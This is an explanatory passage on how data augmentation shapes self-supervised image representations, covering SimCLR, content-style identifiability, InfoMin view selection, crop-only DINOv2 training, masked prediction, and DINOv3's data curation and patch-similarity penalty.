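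The projection head limits how much information is lost from the final embedding $h$, which is taken before the head. In a test that added rotations to the training augmentations, a classifier identified an image's rotation with 67.6% accuracy from $h$ but only 25.6% from the head's output, where guessing gives 25%. The head had discarded almost all the information about rotation in $h$. Using $h$ also gave ImageNet accuracy more than 10 points higher than using the head's output.

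### Separating content from style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what this kind of training can learn. They describe an image as $x = f(c, s)$. The content $c$ is everything that augmentation leaves unchanged, and the style $s$ is everything it may change. An altered copy is $\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$, with the same content and a new style. Content may influence style, as when an animal's species affects its colour.

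Their main theorem concerns a network $g$, with outputs between 0 and 1, that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|^2 - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

The first term makes the outputs for the two copies similar. The entropy $H$ is largest when the outputs for different images spread evenly over the whole range, so the second term prevents the network from giving every image the same output. SimCLR's loss approximates this objective when each batch contains very many copies.

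The theorem states that $g(x)$ then contains all of the content and none of the style. It assumes unlimited data, a perfect minimum and the following conditions:

- The function $f$ is smooth and reversible, so an image determines both its content and its style.
- Content and style vary continuously, and almost every combination of them can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing between copies, and the changes cover a whole range of nearby values.
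- The network's output has as many numbers as there are content variables.

The proof has four steps:

1. Some function of the content alone gives both copies the same output and spreads the outputs evenly. Both terms can therefore reach their best values together.
2. Any other minimiser must also achieve both.
3. If its output depended on style, some copies would have different outputs, so the first term would be above zero.
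4. The output therefore depends only on content. A smooth function that spreads this content evenly over the range must be reversible, so it loses none of it.

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theory on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot and a cow. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR's type of loss and measured how well other models could recover known properties from its output. The table gives accuracy for the object's class, where guessing gives about 0.14, and the share of variation explained for the background's hue.

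| Alterations | Object class | Background hue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Rotation and colour distortion | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |

When small crops were the only augmentation, the network's output encoded the background's hue perfectly but was useless for identifying the object. This is direct evidence, at least in simple artificial scenes, of the colour shortcut that Chen and colleagues had suspected.

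The theorem doesn't predict this failure. Cropping does not change the object's class, so the class counts as content, and the output should contain both class and hue. Class accuracy was 1.00 when the researchers changed the positions of the object and the spotlight in the rendering program instead of cropping the finished picture. They suggest that ordinary augmentations violate the theorem's conditions by creating pictures the rendering program could not produce and by changing several properties together. A small crop may also miss the object entirely, and then the two copies do not share its class.

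### How much two copies should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, proposed a rule for choosing augmentations. The two copies, $v_1$ and $v_2$, should share all the information needed for the later task and as little else as possible:

$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y) = I(v_2;y) = I(x;y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label in the later task, and mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For instance, distinguishing eight equally common species takes three bits of information. The network cannot learn to separate all the species if the copies share only two bits, while if they share ten, at least seven are irrelevant to the task and may harm generalisation.

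In ImageNet tests, accuracy rose and then fell as augmentation became stronger. It peaked at a minimum crop area of 20% and at a colour jitter strength of 1.0.

Another experiment controlled what the two inputs had in common. One input was a video of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph, and the other was a single picture that shared chosen properties with a later frame. The digits and backgrounds each came in ten kinds, so guessing either one gives an error of about 90%.

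| Shared property | Error on digit | Error on background | Error in position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

When the inputs shared all three properties, the network learned about the background and almost nothing about the digit. Sharing the necessary information is therefore not enough if the network has an easier way to match the inputs.

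The rule is hard to apply without knowing the later task. When Tian and colleagues trained a program to reduce the shared information without labels, it usually removed too much. Adding a small number of labels largely solved the problem.

### The cost for flowers

Some flower species differ mainly in colour, so a network that ignores colour may confuse them. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes colour jitter as helpful for most ImageNet classes but harmful for flowers, and rotation as the reverse.

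Xiao and colleagues designed a network that could keep this information. One output is invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others remains sensitive to one of them. In the colour-sensitive output, two copies of a photograph count as a match only if they have had the same colour change, so the network must preserve colour to match them.

They trained a ResNet-50 on about 125,000 ImageNet photographs, then trained a linear classifier on ten labelled examples of each of 102 kinds of flower. The classifier scored 77.6% with only the fully invariant output and 79.5% with the colour-sensitive output as well. On a dataset of 1,010 plant and animal species, adding the colour-sensitive output raised accuracy from 38.5% to 42.9%.

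These gains are only weak evidence that losing colour was the problem. Adding the rotation-sensitive output instead raised flower accuracy to 80.0%, and adding a texture-sensitive output raised it to 80.5%. Each addition also gave the classifier more features. Strong colour distortion does not always prevent accurate flower recognition, since the embeddings of SimCLR's widest ResNet-50 gave 95.0% accuracy on flowers.

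### Training with crops alone

*Feature Dropout* notes that common colour changes can alter the correct label in some tasks, and concludes that invariance cannot fully explain why augmentation helps. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network could learn without such augmentations.

DINOv2, a method from Meta, uses two versions of a vision transformer, called the student and the teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same photograph, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The student also receives some images with patches hidden and learns to predict the teacher's features for those patches.

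Moutakanni and colleagues compared four augmentation recipes on about 142 million photographs. The usual photometric changes, which alter pixel values, were colour jitter, conversion to grey, blur and solarisation. The first two recipes also included flips. All figures come from linear classifiers on the frozen network.

| Augmentation | ImageNet | ImageNet, without masked prediction | iNaturalist |
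| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate changes for every crop (standard) | 84.4% | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| The same changes for all crops of a photograph | 84.0% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| Random resized crops only | 83.5% | 82.6% | 71.1% |
| Crops without random resizing only | 83.4% | 82.1% | 71.4% |

Removing every augmentation except simple crops and masking lowered the ImageNet score by only 1.0 point. The network still worked without masked prediction, though the gap widened to 1.9 points.

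The second row shows a test of why augmentation helps. Applying the same changes to every crop gives the network more varied pictures but does not directly train it to ignore the changes. This method scored 1.3 points below the standard one when trained on ImageNet, but only 0.4 points below on the largest dataset. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by supplying more varied examples, which fits the earlier finding that it helps less when real data are plentiful.

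The measurements do not fully separate variety from invariance, because networks trained with shared changes were still nearly as invariant as those trained with separate changes. The average similarity between embeddings of differently altered copies was 0.69 with the standard method of separate changes, 0.64 with shared changes and 0.56 with simple crops.

Earlier studies had found augmentation indispensable. Moutakanni and colleagues cite results in which SimCLR lost 27.6 points on ImageNet when random resized crops were the only augmentation left. They attribute much of the difference to small datasets and unsuitable training settings. When they trained DINOv2 on ImageNet with random resized crops alone, it reached 49.6% accuracy with settings intended for long runs on large datasets and 78.7% with settings intended for ImageNet. Changing only the learning rate (the step size) raised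 accuracy from 49.6% to 74.2%.

Some need for augmentation remained. Longer training on ImageNet without augmentation reduced accuracy, probably because of overfitting. The gap between the standard method and the best crop-only method also grew with model size, from 0.6 points for the smaller transformers to 1.5 for the largest.

Removing the photometric changes often helped on unfamiliar kinds of image. With networks trained on ImageNet-22k, simple crops outperformed the standard method on five of six satellite and medical datasets, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. They also raised accuracy on traffic signs from 80.3% to 85.1%, but lowered it on company logos from 80.1% to 76.9%.

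### Predicting hidden patches

Masked prediction can also be the whole training task. The program hides part of an image, and the network predicts either the missing pixels, as in the masked autoencoder (MAE), or the features of the missing region, as in I-JEPA. Neither method needs to train the network to produce similar features for two differently altered copies of an image.

These methods still use some augmentation. According to Moutakanni and colleagues, MAE and I-JEPA both use random resized crops, and BEiT, another masked method, adds colour jitter. With frozen networks trained on ImageNet, MAE reached 78.0% and I-JEPA 79.3%. When trained on the larger ImageNet-22k, DINOv2 with simple crops reached 84.0%, but I-JEPA reached only 71.3%. The networks differed in size and training, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the training task. Methods that predict missing pixels tend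 to do better when researchers fine-tune the whole network.

Combining crop matching with masked prediction has mixed effects. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) added masked prediction to DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, in vision transformers of four sizes. This change improved image classification, object detection and the outlining of objects at every size, but at three of the four it increased the error in estimating optical flow, the movement of each point between two video frames.

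### What models of 2025 and 2026 use

Many large vision models still use hand-made augmentation. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights, using both crop matching and masked prediction. They took two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph. They also randomly scaled the patches' position coordinates by a factor between 0.5 and 2 to make the model less sensitive to resolution and scale. The public ImageNet recipe that *Growing to See* follows also keeps the usual photometric changes.

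Part of the prior knowledge now enters through the choice of photographs. To train DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion Instagram images. They used DINOv2's embeddings to group similar images and selected 1.69 billion that covered the groups evenly. They then added images resembling those in existing datasets, and some of the datasets themselves. In shorter test runs, this mixture gave 87.0% accuracy on iNaturalist, compared with 70.1% for the unselected images. This 16.9-point gap is far larger than the 2.2 points that Moutakanni and colleagues lost on an earlier version of iNaturalist by using only simple crops. DINOv2 itself learned with the standard augmentations, so the assumptions behind those augmentations may also have influenced which photographs DINOv3 trained on.

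Specialised models use augmentations adapted to their images. *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) applies DINOv2's method to three-dimensional scans, which have no colour. It replaces the colour changes with contrast changes and several kinds of noise, including one that imitates a scanner artefact. Some scans have only about 30 slices, so the program also chooses each crop's depth separately from its height and width. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* blurs only 1% of the crops from its cell images.

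### What cropping and masking still assume

Matching crops assumes that different regions of a picture have the same meaning, as *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) states. The assumption is reasonable for a close-up of a cat, but less so for a street scene, where one crop may show a bicycle and another a shop window.

The size of the crops determines how strong this assumption is. The simplest recipe of Moutakanni and colleagues resizes a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and takes large crops of 224 by 224 and small ones of 98 by 98. Any two large crops share at least 73% of their area, and any large crop contains at least 45% of any small one. Random resized crops can be much smaller, so two of them may not overlap at all. Small crops can still be useful. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that adding them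 raised DINO's accuracy by 3.4 points, a larger gain than for the other methods it compared.

Too much emphasis on matching whole crops may also damage local detail. As DINOv3's training continued, its image classification kept improving, but its ability to outline objects declined after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues found that the features of individual patches were becoming more like the summary of the whole image. They added a penalty that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network:

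$$\|X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top\|^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ contains the current network's features for one patch, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ contains those of the earlier version. The penalty restored much of the lost detail within 10,000 steps.

Masking assumes that the visible part of an image helps predict the hidden part. Half a bicycle wheel is enough to predict the other half, but healthy breast tissue may reveal little about a tiny speck of calcium behind a mask. The designer also has to decide how much to hide and in what pattern. If the mask covers only isolated patches, a network may be able to fill them in from nearby texture, whereas a mask over a whole object may leave too little evidence to predict it.
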